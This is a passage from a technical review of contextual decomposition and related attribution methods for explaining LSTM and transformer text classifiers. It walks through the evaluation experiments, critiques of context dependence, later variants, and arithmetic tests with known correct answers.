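Murdoch and colleagues cared more about phrases. In "used to be my favorite", only CD scored "favorite" as positive, and it scored "used to be" as strongly negative. To find out whether this was typical, they searched the Yelp data for phrases of at most five words that contain a shorter phrase of the opposite sentiment. They labeled a phrase positive if the n-gram logistic regression gave it a score above 1.5, and negative if the score was below −1.5.

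A method passes this test if positive subphrases tend to get positive scores and negative ones negative scores. The two distributions were nearly identical for the four older methods but clearly separate for CD. Murdoch and colleagues plotted this result without reporting a statistic, so the size of the difference is hard to compare with the other experiments.

The researchers also tested longer phrases. They searched the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) for reviews containing a phrase that makes up between one third and two thirds of the review and has the opposite sentiment label to the whole. One such review begins "It's easy to love Robin Tunney" and praises her looks and acting, but ends by complaining that "it gets harder and harder to understand her choices". Of the methods compared, only contextual decomposition (CD) scored the first half as positive.

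To measure the separation across all such phrases, Murdoch and colleagues used a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Let $F_-(t)$ be the share of negative phrases that score at or below a cut-off $t$, and $F_+(t)$ the same share for positive phrases. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_t\,[F_-(t) - F_+(t)]$$

If half the phrases are positive, the best cut-off sorts $(1 + D)/2$ of them correctly. The last column of the table gives this share.

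| Method | $D$ | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.74 | 87.0% |
| Gradient×Input | 0.61 | 80.5% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.58 | 79.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 66.5% |
| Cell decomposition (2017) | 0 | 50.0% |

Cell decomposition's $D$ of zero understates how badly it did, because it tended to score negative phrases higher than positive ones. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases, but its $D$ is still above zero because positive phrases tended to score higher than negative ones, and the best cut-off between them does not have to be at a score of zero.

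The way the search selected phrases helps explain these failures. Every positive phrase in the sample came from a negative review, and every negative phrase from a positive one, so any influence of the whole review pushes a phrase's score in the wrong direction. Integrated gradients are especially vulnerable because their word scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. That change will often be negative for a negative review, and a phrase that covers half the review can easily receive part of that negative total. Murdoch and colleagues concluded that the older methods build information about the whole document into their phrase scores "in complex, unspecified ways".

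They also called it "strong evidence for the superiority of CD" that its closest rivals here, Gradient×Input and leave-one-out, had been the weakest methods on single words. Those two were the weakest on Yelp, but this experiment used SST, where leave-one-out had scored slightly better than cell decomposition. Still, no method except CD came near the top in both tests. Another weakness is that the search compared the phrase's label with the review's label rather than with the LSTM's prediction. The network misclassifies about one in eight SST sentences, and probably more among reviews as mixed as these, so some of the phrases may have agreed with the prediction.

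### Negations and nearest neighbours

The negation experiment used CD's interaction scores. SST divides each phrase into two smaller ones. Murdoch and colleagues searched the training set for phrases of fewer than ten words whose first part has a negation near its start and whose second part has positive or negative sentiment. Their list had eleven negation terms, including "never", "lacks" and "nobody". If the method works, the interaction score should be positive for "isn't a bad film" and negative for "isn't very interesting".

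CD's scores clearly separated positive from negative negations, and both groups were near the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions. Leave-one-out captured some of the interactions, but its scores for the two groups overlapped noticeably around zero.

This experiment reveals more about the LSTM than the word test does. In a model that just adds up word weights, every interaction is zero, so agreement with such a model can't explain the result. The human labels only determine which sign to expect. But the evidence is again a set of plots, and it comes from the network's training sentences.

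Murdoch and colleagues also averaged the vector $\beta_T$ over all occurrences of each word or two-part interaction, then looked for the averages that pointed in the most similar direction. The neighbours of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "never satisfactory", those of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", and those of "bad" included "dull" and "awful".

These lists are sensible, and ordinary word embeddings would not guarantee them. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* that words with opposite meanings often occur in similar contexts and so get similar embeddings. But an LSTM trained on sentiment has to separate such words somehow. Murdoch and colleagues also showed only five queries, with no other method for comparison, and called the evidence anecdotal.

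### Is a linear model a fair reference?

Arras and colleagues rejected the word test, calling the comparison with a bag-of-words model "not adequate". Such a model ignores word order and gives each word the same weight everywhere, but an LSTM can use order and context. If "used to be" changes how the LSTM processes "favorite", a faithful score for "favorite" in that sentence may have to differ from its bag-of-words coefficient.

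They thought the phrase tests might mislead for the same reason, since neither the n-gram scores nor the human labels take the rest of the sentence into account. For the SST labels, Socher and colleagues had three people rate each of 215,154 phrases on a slider from very negative to very positive. They showed the phrases in random order, outside their sentences, so that the surrounding text would not influence the ratings. The label of "a bad film" is therefore the same whether or not "isn't" comes before it.

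Murdoch and colleagues had justified the test in advance, arguing that people generally treat the coefficients of a sufficiently accurate logistic regression as "a gold standard for interpretability" and that, for sentiment, the coefficients order words sensibly. They wrote that one should therefore expect "a meaningful relationship" between these coefficients and valid scores from an LSTM. Jin and colleagues used the test for a similar reason, saying that the coefficients of an accurate linear model could represent the general importance of words.

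The accuracy figures partly support this. With error rates of 4.6% and 5.7%, the two Yelp models must give the same answer on at least 89.7% of the test reviews, even if they never make the same mistake. On SST the minimum is 70.4%. A correlation near zero between the LSTM explanations and the linear model's weights would therefore be a reason to suspect the explanation method.

A higher correlation is not always better, though. Using the coefficients themselves as scores would give a correlation of exactly 1 without using the LSTM at all. People use LSTMs because they handle some sentences better than a linear model, and in those sentences faithful scores should differ from the coefficients. Nobody knows how high the correlation of a perfectly faithful method would be.

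Direct feed comes close to being such a table. It runs the LSTM, but never on the whole text, so "favorite" gets the same score in every review. That score can't show how the network used the word in a particular review, yet direct feed scored higher than CD on SST and Yelp in Jin and colleagues' experiments. A method can evidently do well on this test without any information about the prediction it is supposed to explain.

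CD's relevant part is meant to be the phrase's own contribution, without the context, so a reference that ignores context suits CD better than Arras and colleagues allowed. It suits the competing methods much less. In the first "not good" example, leave-one-out gave "good" a score of −1. This correctly describes the effect of deleting the word, but it would count as an error in the 2018 experiments because "good" is a positive word. Part of CD's advantage may therefore come from being the only method in the comparison designed to measure what the reference measures.

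Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made a related criticism of the "used to be my favorite" example in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, using it to illustrate the mistake of assuming that a network reasons as people do. To show how far the two can differ, they trained a network to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, and it reached 65.7% accuracy. When they replaced the questions with empty strings, the network kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, usually with little loss of confidence. A person would expect an explanation to highlight the question, but for many of these answers a faithful explanation would give it little weight.

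Ju and colleagues still gave some weight to agreement with human judgement. A method that never sees human annotations can only get its scores from the network, so if the scores match human judgement, the network must contain something that matches too. CD is such a method because it uses only the LSTM's weights and the text. Its 2018 results are good evidence that the LSTMs had learned the usual sentiment of words and phrases, and that CD can recover it even when the surrounding text has the opposite sentiment.

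The same results do not show whether the LSTM relied on those words for its prediction. In the "good but" example, CD gives "good" a clearly positive score although the network has discarded almost everything it stored about the word. The word test would count that score as a success because "good" has a positive coefficient. In his thesis, Murdoch wrote that validation was a recurring challenge and that each new method called for a new evaluation scheme, but he left the CD experiments unchanged. To find out what a network relies on, researchers have to change its input or give it a task with a known answer, and Arras and colleagues did both.

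## Does the relevant part depend only on the chosen words?

Jin and colleagues found that CD's formulas don't limit the relevant part to what the phrase contributes by itself. The relevant part of "good", for example, also depends on the rest of the review.

Their argument starts from interaction scores, such as the score of "not good" minus the scores of its two words. Game theory measures the surplus of a coalition in the same way, as what its members earn together minus what they earn on their own. The subtraction gives the surplus only if each word's score really describes the word on its own. Non-additivity, which CD satisfies, is therefore not enough. Jin and colleagues also require context independence: for any two texts $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ that contain the phrase $p$, its score $\phi$ must be the same,

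$$\phi(p, x) = \phi(p, \tilde{x})$$

### Where the context gets in

The context enters through CD's rule for activation functions. Without a bias, the phrase's share of a tanh is

$$\beta' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta) + \tanh(\beta + \gamma) - \tanh(\gamma)\big]$$

Only the first term is free of $\gamma$. The other two measure how much the phrase adds to what the context has already put into the function. With $\beta = 1$, the rule gives the following credit in three different contexts:

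| Context $\gamma$ | Phrase alone | Phrase added to the context | Credited amount $\beta'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.031 | 0.396 |
| −2 | 0.762 | 0.202 | 0.482 |

The phrase contributes the same input to the tanh each time, but its credit falls by almost half when the context has already pushed the tanh into its flat region. The tanh is flat at both ends, so a context that strongly opposes the phrase also lowers the credit. The credit is highest, at 0.843, when $\gamma = -0.5$ and the phrase moves the input across the steep middle of the curve. It never falls below 0.381, because it always includes half of the tanh of the phrase's input alone.

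In a single coordinate, the context can't change the sign of the credit, because tanh is an increasing function. But a CD score adds up many coordinates with different output weights, so the context can change the sign of the total. Suppose a phrase has a relevant memory of 1 in two coordinates, with weights of 1 and −0.8, and the output gate is fully open. Without context, the phrase scores 0.152. If the context adds 2 to the first coordinate and nothing to the second, the score becomes −0.213. The phrase now appears to oppose the class it supported before, although its relevant memory is the same.

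The context can also affect the relevant part in places other than the final tanh. At every word, CD applies the same kind of averaging to the input gate, the forget gate and the candidate content. The context also affects the relevant part through the output gate, which CD does not divide.

### Interactions that disappear

The equal split inside activation functions can hide an interaction completely. Suppose a text has only two words, each of which adds 1 to the same memory coordinate. Either word alone would produce $\tanh(1) = 0.762$, but together they produce $\tanh(2) = 0.964$. Measured against the sum of their separate values, the interaction is −0.559, which means each word makes the other partly redundant.

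CD gives each word a share of 0.482 and the two-word phrase 0.964, so its interaction score is zero. The shares in a two-term linearisation always add up to the function's value, so when two parts make up the whole input to an activation function, the subtraction removes their interaction inside it. CD still detects interactions that come from multiplying gates and content, such as the one between "not" and "good" in the small network above. Even there, using each word's output with zeros in place of the other word gives an interaction of −0.035, compared with CD's −0.040.

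The problem matters for anyone who uses CD to study how words combine. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, built a measure of interaction on it, which they called decompositional interdependence. For two sets of words $A$ and $B$ and the hidden state at word $t$, it is

$$DI^t(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h^t_{A \cup B} - (h^t_A + h^t_B)\rVert}{\lVert h^t_{A \cup B}\rVert}$$

where $h^t_A$ is the relevant part when $A$ is the chosen set. The value is zero if the two relevant parts simply add up.

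Saphra and Lopez called CD's split an approximation and distinguished two kinds of error. The first, the numerical gap between the sum of the two parts and the network's actual output, had a mean relative size below $10^{-5}$. The second is error in dividing credit between the chosen words and their interactions with the rest. They noted that changing the other words might alter the relevant part, and that checking the sum would not reveal this. They considered the second error crucial because they wanted to measure interactions.

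Their results nevertheless made linguistic sense. They trained an LSTM to predict the next word and applied the measure to English sentences with known grammatical structure. Words closer together in the sentence were generally more interdependent. Among pairs the same distance apart, interdependence tended to fall as the words became more distant in the grammatical tree. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", for example, "trick" is one step from "questions" in the tree but four from "the". CD's interactions evidently carry information about the network, even though the split is imperfect. Saphra and Lopez had no independent measure of the true interactions, so it is unknown how much larger or smaller CD's interactions would be without the second error.

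### Does context dependence spoil the ranking?

Jin and colleagues' argument refutes the claim that $\beta$ comes solely from the phrase, and the tanh table provides two counterexamples. But a score can depend on context and still rank the words of a sentence well. Leave-one-out, integrated gradients and Shapley values all depend on context by design. A word's importance to one prediction should depend on the rest of the sentence.

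If the relevant part depended only on the chosen words, "good" would get the same score in "good but" as in "good food". But CD's score for "good" already depends too little on "but" to measure importance well, so making it less dependent on context would not help.

The final tanh also does less damage within a text than the table might suggest. Let $c$ be the final memory in one coordinate, which is the same whichever word the user chooses. A word with relevant memory $\beta$ then gets the share

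$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta) + \tanh(c) - \tanh(c - \beta)\big]$$

This always increases with $\beta$, so in a single coordinate the last step can't reverse the order of two words in the same text. With several coordinates it can, because the function saturates more in some than in others, but these reversals aren't systematic.

Between texts, a larger relevant memory can give a smaller value even with only one coordinate. A relevant memory of 1 gives 0.396 when $\gamma = 2$, while a relevant memory of 0.5 gives 0.462 when $\gamma = 0$. The weakness is therefore more likely to affect tests that pool words from many reviews, such as the correlation with logistic regression coefficients, than tests that compare words within one text. Chen and colleagues later took CD's poor deletion results as confirmation of this critique, but those results do not follow from the critique alone.

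### The changed rules of agglomerative CD

One extension of CD had already replaced the rule for activation functions, though for a different reason. In *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) wanted to apply CD to other networks, including convolutional image classifiers, and to choose automatically which phrases to show a user. Their agglomerative CD (ACD) starts with single words and repeatedly adds a neighbouring word to a phrase. It ranks the possible extensions by how much each would increase the phrase's score, and it displays the resulting hierarchy.

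Singh and colleagues first carried the 2018 rules over to image networks almost unchanged, but the results were poor on a deep network. They therefore made two changes. Many image networks use the activation function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones as they are. For it, ACD uses

$$\beta' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta + \gamma) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$$

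All interaction inside the function now goes to $\gamma'$. The same rule for tanh would give the phrase 0.762 in every row of the table above, so at this step it does what Jin and colleagues ask for.

The second change brings the context back. In a layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, ACD divides the bias between the two parts in proportion to their size:

$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b$$

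Suppose $W\beta = 1$ and $b = 2$. The phrase gets 3 if the context contributes nothing, 2 if the context contributes 1, and 1.5 if it contributes 3. Jin and colleagues attributed ACD's failure to meet their requirement to this rule as well. In image networks, the context can also affect the result through max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values. The whole input determines which value is largest, and the phrase or image patch receives only its own part of that value.

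Context dependence is a bigger problem for ACD than for a list of word scores because ACD uses differences between scores to build its hierarchy. In one example, an SST LSTM wrongly classified a review as positive. ACD found a positive phrase, "a great ensemble cast", and a negative one, "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary". The prediction became positive only when the two joined, so Singh and colleagues suggested that the LSTM had learned a mistaken positive interaction between them, a diagnosis that depends on the two phrases' separate scores being reliable.

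Singh and colleagues also asked eleven graduate students to compare explanations from ACD, CD, integrated gradients and leave-one-out. On SST, only ACD and CD helped the students identify the more accurate of two models more often than chance, and the two methods did not differ significantly. The students ranked ACD highest for increasing their trust in the model. This supports the hierarchy as a way to present scores, but it is not evidence of faithfulness.

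### Averaging over other contexts

Jin and colleagues proposed to remove the dependence by averaging over many contexts. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", one could replace the words next to it with other plausible words, measure the effect of removing "very" from each new sentence, and take the mean. For a context of $N$ words around a phrase $p$, they define its importance as

$$\phi(p, x) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_\delta}\big[s(x_{-\delta}; \hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\delta} \setminus p;\, \hat{x}_\delta)\big]$$

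Here $s$ is the class score, $x_{-\delta}$ is the text without the $N$ surrounding words, and $\hat{x}_\delta$ is a random replacement for those words. The backslash means the method also masks the phrase. If $N$ covers the whole sentence, the score no longer depends on the particular sentence.

Most longer phrases occur rarely or never in the training data, so it provides too few of the other contexts. Jin and colleagues therefore trained a language model on the same data to generate the replacement words, and used it in two algorithms.

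Sampling and occlusion (SOC) applies leave-one-out to each sampled text. With $K$ samples, the score is

$$\phi(p, x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[s(x_{-\delta}; \hat{x}^{(k)}_\delta) - s(x_{-\{\delta,p\}}; \hat{x}^{(k)}_\delta; 0_p)\big]$$

where $0_p$ stands for padding tokens in place of the phrase. In the first "not good" example, adding "good" raised the score by 2 in an otherwise empty text but lowered it by 1 after "not". If one sampled context in ten contains "not" and the others have no effect on "good", SOC gives the word $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 1.7$. It gives the same score whether the original sentence contained "not" or not.

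Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) applies the same idea inside the network. It runs the sampled texts through the LSTM and records the inputs $h$ to each activation function. When it then scores the phrase, it uses

$$\beta' = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{h}\big[\sigma(h) - \sigma(h - \beta)\big]$$

for each activation function $\sigma$. If the contexts 0, 2 and −2 from the tanh table are equally likely, the phrase gets the average of 0.762, 0.031 and 0.202, which is 0.332, in all three.

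SCD also changes the rule for products. For two factors with parts $\beta_1, \gamma_1$ and $\beta_2, \gamma_2$, the phrase receives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\beta_1 + \gamma_1) \odot (\beta_2 + \gamma_2) - \gamma_1 \odot \gamma_2\big]$$

When multiplied out, this expression contains $\beta_1 \odot \beta_2$ and both cross-terms. CD discards the cross-terms between the phrase and its actual neighbours, whereas SCD includes their average over typical neighbours in the phrase's score. An SCD score therefore measures a phrase's usual effect, including its usual interactions, in texts like the training data. This is a sensible meaning for a context-independent score, but it differs from the phrase's contribution by itself.

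In practice the independence is approximate. Jin and colleagues used a window of $N = 10$ words and $K = 20$ samples. Words outside the window can still influence the score, both directly and through the language model, which generates replacements that fit the remaining text. Different random samples can also give the same phrase different scores. The averaging also takes a lot of computation, because SOC runs the LSTM twice per sample, or 40 times for each phrase.

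### What the repairs gained

Jin and colleagues compared the new methods with CD and ACD in the same tests of correlation described earlier. They also included a method called Statistic, which averages over contexts from the training data instead of generating them. For single words, the correlations with the linear model's coefficients on the LSTMs were:

| Method | SST words | Yelp words | TACRED words |
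|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.623 | 0.745 | 0.651 |
| ACD | 0.250 | 0.502 | 0.029 |
| Statistic | 0.727 | 0.909 | 0.766 |
| SCD | 0.715 | 0.779 | 0.682 |
| SOC | 0.723 | 0.768 | 0.735 |

For phrases, they compared the scores with the human sentiment labels in SST:

| Method | SST phrases |
|---|---|
| CD | 0.473 |
| ACD | 0.186 |
| Statistic | 0.496 |
| SCD | 0.566 |
| SOC | 0.565 |

SCD and SOC improved on CD in every column. The gains were about 0.09 to 0.10 on SST, for both words and phrases, but only 0.02 to 0.03 on Yelp. The Statistic method did best on single words, which occur often enough in the training data to average over. Its advantage disappeared on phrases, which supports the decision to generate contexts.

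Another of their results suggests that varying contexts lower CD's correlation in this test. They averaged each word's scores over the SST test sentences before computing the correlation. This raised CD's correlation from 0.623 to 0.696 and SCD's only from 0.715 to 0.735, so the gap between them shrank by more than half. For phrases, averaging raised CD's correlation only from 0.473 to 0.478, perhaps because few phrases occur more than once.

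As in the 2018 tests, however, the references ignore context, which favours a method that averages over contexts. Jin and colleagues acknowledged that context independence turns the task into global explanation, which describes a model's average behaviour. Their results show that SCD and SOC describe the general meaning of words and phrases to the LSTM better than CD does, but not that either method is better at finding the words responsible for one prediction.

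Direct feed, which runs the network on the chosen phrase alone, beat both new methods on Yelp words and nearly matched them on SST phrases with a fraction of the computation. To show its weakness, Jin and colleagues trained another SST LSTM with isolated words, given the opposite label, added to the training data. The network was as accurate on whole sentences as before, but direct feed's correlations fell to −0.38 for words and 0.09 for phrases, while those of SCD and SOC stayed above 0.60 and 0.55. A network's response to a phrase alone can evidently be a poor guide to how it treats the same words in a sentence, so direct feed is not a safe way to achieve context independence.

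ACD's very low correlations are harder to explain. Singh and colleagues reported that their two changes made little difference on the small SST model. They referred to the 2018 rules for LSTM layers and defined the new ones only for other layers, such as ReLU. But Jin and colleagues describe ACD as replacing the activation rule with $\beta' = \sigma(\beta)$ in general. For a sigmoid gate, this rule gives a phrase 0.5 even when $\beta$ is zero. If Jin and colleagues used it for the gates in their LSTM implementation, they tested a different method from the one Singh and colleagues applied to SST, and the low correlations are weak evidence about that earlier method.

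### Giving the phrase more of its interactions

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, changed CD in the opposite direction. They studied whether an LSTM trained to predict the next word predicts a singular or plural verb. In "The boys near the car greet", the verb must agree with "boys", so the network has to carry the subject's number past "near the car". These words help determine when the information reaches the output. The original CD treats their effect on the gates as an interaction and removes it from the subject's score, so it discards relevant information along with the interference.

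Their generalised CD treats the two factors in each product differently. The source is the content in the memory or the candidate vector, and the gate determines how much of it passes. If the chosen phrase supplies the source, the product goes into the relevant part, even if the context supplies the gate's contribution. If the phrase supplies only the gate's contribution, the product stays in the irrelevant part. With $S$ for a source and $G$ for a gate, the rule adds $S_\beta \odot G_\gamma$ to the relevant part but not $S_\gamma \odot G_\beta$. Jumelet and colleagues took the idea from LRP for LSTMs, which also passes relevance to the signal and not to the gate.

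In the "good but" example, "good" supplies the memory and "but" closes the forget gate, so the rule now multiplies the phrase's memory by the gate's actual value, which is almost zero. "Good" scores about 0 instead of 0.094, in line with leave-one-out. "But" still scores zero, so the rule removes the false credit for "good" without showing which word caused the loss.

In the hand-worked "not good" network, the relevant memory of "good" falls from 0.381 to 0.296 because it now includes the effect of "not" on the input gate. If the last step is unchanged from the original method, the score of "good" drops from 0.185 to 0.145, close to the LRP value of 0.146. The scores of "not" and "good" then add up to the output of 0.089, and the interaction score is zero. This change makes the method better at describing how the network used "good" but worse at showing the negation. Jin and colleagues' requirements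 and the new interaction rule serve different purposes, and no single set of rules is likely to satisfy both.

Jumelet and colleagues made three further changes:

- They average over all orders of the terms in an activation function instead of always putting the bias first. With the bias first, they argued, its contribution ignores the size of the other terms and tends to be too large.
- They split the output gate and keep only the contributions from the phrase and the bias.
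- They credit the product of two biases to the phrase while the network is reading it, whereas the original method always puts that product in the irrelevant part.

The order of the terms turned out to matter a great deal. In one experiment, they scored the two verb forms using only the subject's relevant part, excluding all interactions with biases. They then checked how often the correct form had the higher score:

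| Sentences | Full network | Bias always first | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, singular subject | 100% | 7.7% | 69.7% |
| Simple, plural subject | 100% | 65.7% | 100% |
| Singular subject, singular noun in between | 99.2% | 14.8% | 72.7% |
| Plural subject, singular noun in between | 92.0% | 82.7% | 100% |

The network and the sentences are the same in both decompositions. Jumelet and colleagues found the effect only after the paper was reviewed, and they reported both versions. Both support their main conclusion that the network treats singular as the default, stores that default partly in its biases, and predicts a plural verb only when it has evidence from the subject. But the jump from 7.7% to 69.7% shows how much a CD result can depend on the convention of putting the bias first.

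These experiments test whether the parts of a decomposition are useful for studying grammar. Jumelet and colleagues did not compare the method's word rankings with those of other attribution methods.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Transformers, which have replaced LSTMs in most language software, have no memory cell. They process a text in layers, and in each layer an attention mechanism computes a new vector for every position as a weighted sum of vectors from the other positions. Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, adapted CD to this design. They keep the split into $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and the 2018 averaging rule for activation functions, and add a rule for attention:

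$$\beta^a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\beta^v_j, \qquad \gamma^a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\gamma^v_j$$

The vector at position $j$ is split into $\beta^v_j$ and $\gamma^v_j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives it. Hsu and colleagues do not split the weights because leaving them intact is simpler and, in their experience, reliable. But the weights, like the output gate of an LSTM, depend on all the words, so a phrase's score includes the context's influence on the weights.

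The activation rule also makes the relevant part depend on the context. With ReLU and $\beta = 1$, the phrase's contribution is 1 when $\gamma$ is 0 or 2, but 0.5 when $\gamma = -2$. Jin and colleagues' critique therefore applies to this version as well.

Hsu and colleagues used the method mainly to find circuits, small sets of attention components that reproduce much of a network's behaviour. On a transformer that classified pathology reports, their circuit recovered 46.0% of the full model's performance, compared with 41.9% for path patching, an established method that replaces internal values and measures the effect. Their circuit had 30 components and the path patching circuit had 18, so the larger size may explain part of the difference. Their search took about half as long as path patching.

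For words and phrases, they presented lists of the highest-scoring examples, such as "fun" and "a beautiful madness" for positive sentiment, and surveyed eleven graduate students. CD helped the students identify the better model more often than LIME or SHAP (the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP), while integrated gradients did about as well as CD or better. Neither the lists nor the survey tests whether the highest-scoring words were the ones the model relied on.

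Jin and colleagues had already run their correlation tests on BERT, a transformer, using their own adaptation of CD. CD's word correlations were 0.233 on SST, 0.265 on Yelp and 0.005 on TACRED, compared with 0.548, 0.718 and 0.798 for SCD. CD's correlations were far higher on LSTMs, but leave-one-out also scored only 0.223 on SST with BERT. Hsu and colleagues' later attention rule may produce different scores, so these results do not show how well their version would do.

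More recent work has tested word rankings on transformers with related methods. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, split every internal vector into one part per input token (a word or piece of a word) and, like Hsu and colleagues, keep the attention weights fixed. They also keep the output of each neuron fixed and divide it among the tokens according to each token's contribution to the neuron's input. If token $m$ contributes $a_m$, its share is

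$$\frac{\exp(a_m)}{\sum_{m'} \exp(a_{m'})}$$

Here too, a token's credit depends on the context. With two tokens, one that contributes 1 gets 73% of the output if the other contributes 0, but only 27% if the other contributes 2. To test the ranking, Hong and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. On two tasks with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it fell more than with integrated gradients, Gradient×Input and several attention-based methods. When they kept only the highest-scoring tokens instead, the methods performed about equally well.

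That comparison did not include CD. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) also leaves it out, testing two forms of LRP and another decomposition method on subject–verb agreement. The subject determines the form of the verb, so the right answer is known, and the same task could be used to test whether CD's attention rule finds the right word.

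## Does it recover the right answer when the answer is known?

Nobody knows exactly how much each word of a film review should count in an LSTM's prediction, so sentiment tests have to compare explanations with a substitute, such as human labels. Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs on arithmetic instead, where the right scores follow from the task. If a network outputs the sum of two numbers, each number's score should be its own value. To their knowledge, nobody had tested explanations of recurrent networks against known correct scores before.

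### Adding and subtracting two marked numbers

Each input is a sequence of numbers, two of which are marked. At every step the network receives two coordinates, one for a marked number and one for an unmarked number, and the unused coordinate is zero. A sequence with 0.9 and 0.6 marked could look like this:

| Coordinate | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
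| Unmarked | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |

The network must output $n_a + n_b$ in the addition task and $n_a - n_b$ in the subtraction task, where $n_a$ is the first marked number and $n_b$ is the second. Older versions of the problem mark the numbers with a separate flag. Arras and colleagues avoided this because it is unclear how much relevance a flag should get.

Each LSTM has a single hidden unit and 17 trainable parameters. Arras and colleagues trained the networks on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. For addition, the numbers were between 0.5 and 1 or between −1 and −0.5; for subtraction, they were all between 0.5 and 1. About half of the addition networks and a third of the subtraction networks learned the task, with a mean squared error below 0.0001. The study used 50 successful networks per task, so a network's failure to learn the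 arithmetic can't explain a wrong score.

Addition doesn't depend on order, so the network can keep its gates open, ignore the unmarked coordinate and add each marked number to its memory as it arrives. Subtraction is different because swapping 0.9 and 0.6 changes the answer from 0.3 to −0.3. The network has to treat a marked number differently when another one is already in memory.

Arras and colleagues measured the correlation between each marked number and its score, the share of all relevance (in absolute value) that falls on the two marked steps, and the mean squared difference between the network's output and the sum of the two scores. For CD, they ran the code that Murdoch and colleagues had released, with a small change to where a phrase ends that improved CD's results.

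### CD passes one test and fails the other

On addition, both correlations should be 100%:

| Method | First number | Second number | Share on marked steps | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 99.997% | 99.997% | 99.92% | 0.00004 |
| LRP-all | 99.995% | 99.995% | 99.95% | 0.000002 |
| Leave-one-out | 99.990% | 99.990% | 99.82% | 0.0002 |
| Gradient×Input | 99.960% | 99.954% | 99.68% | 0.0024 |
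| LRP-half | 29.0% | 51.5% | 54.1% | 1.1 |
| LRP-abs | 7.0% | 12.4% | 18.0% | 1.3 |
| LRP-prop | 0.8% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 1.3 |

The four versions of LRP differ in how they divide relevance between a gate and the signal it multiplies. LRP-all gives all of it to the signal, and LRP-half splits it equally. LRP-prop divides it in proportion to their values, and LRP-abs uses their absolute values instead.

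On subtraction, the correlations should be +100% and −100%. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across the 50 networks:

| Method | First number | Second number | Share on marked steps | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD | −25.9% (39.1) | −50.0% (29.2) | 49.4% (26.1) | 0.05 |
| LRP-all | 98.5% (3.5) | −99.3% (1.3) | 99.3% (0.6) | 0.0008 |
| Leave-one-out | 99.0% (2.0) | −69.0% (19.1) | 25.4% (16.8) | 0.05 |
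| Gradient×Input | 97.9% (1.6) | −98.8% (0.6) | 98.3% (0.6) | 0.0006 |
| LRP-half | 8% (15) | −29% (6) | 42% (8) | 0.05 |
| LRP-abs | 1% (8) | −23% (11) | 15% (2) | 0.04 |
| LRP-prop | 3% (5) | −8% (19) | 15% (2) | 0.04 |

CD's correlation for the first number has the wrong sign on average. This is unlikely to be chance, because the standard error of the average over 50 networks is only about 5.5 percentage points. The large spread across networks also means CD's scores depend heavily on which solution a network learned, even though all the networks compute the same function.

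Spreading relevance evenly over 13 or 14 steps would put about 15% of it on the marked ones. CD puts more there, so it locates the relevant numbers better than chance. But its squared error is 0.05, compared with about 0.04 for scoring both numbers zero every time, so the sum of its two scores is almost no help in predicting the answer.

### Saturated gates

Arras and colleagues suggested that CD's weakness may come from saturation, especially in the gates, which would make the linearisation inaccurate. The contributions always add up to the gate's value, so any inaccuracy must be in how the credit is divided.

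For example, suppose a sigmoid gate has a bias of zero, the phrase contributes a positive input, and the context contributes a negative input twice as large. The last column below adds the bias's 0.5 to the phrase's share of the gate, because CD counts the phrase's content as relevant when it is multiplied by either one.

| Input from phrase | Input from context | Gate's value | Phrase's share | Context's share | Opening credited to the phrase |
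|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.2 | 0.354 | 0.134 | −0.280 | 0.634 |
| 6 | −12 | 0.002 | 0.250 | −0.748 | 0.750 |

In the first row, the gate opening that CD assigns to the phrase is less than twice the actual opening. In the second, the gate is almost completely shut, but CD counts three quarters of the phrase's content as passing through, about 300 times the true amount. As in the "good but" example, a negative amount in the irrelevant part cancels the excess. Saturation can also reduce a phrase's credit, as in the earlier tanh example.

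Distortions like these could explain both the misplaced relevance and the variation between networks. But Arras and colleagues did not test this, for example by checking whether CD did worse on the networks with more saturated gates.

### A sign that comes from an interaction

Another possible cause would remain even if CD divided every gate perfectly. In subtraction, the two numbers get opposite signs only because the network's response to the second number depends on what it has stored about the first. CD assigns the cross-terms from this interaction to neither number.

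A one-unit LSTM built by hand can show the effect. Let $m_t$ be the marked coordinate, and set

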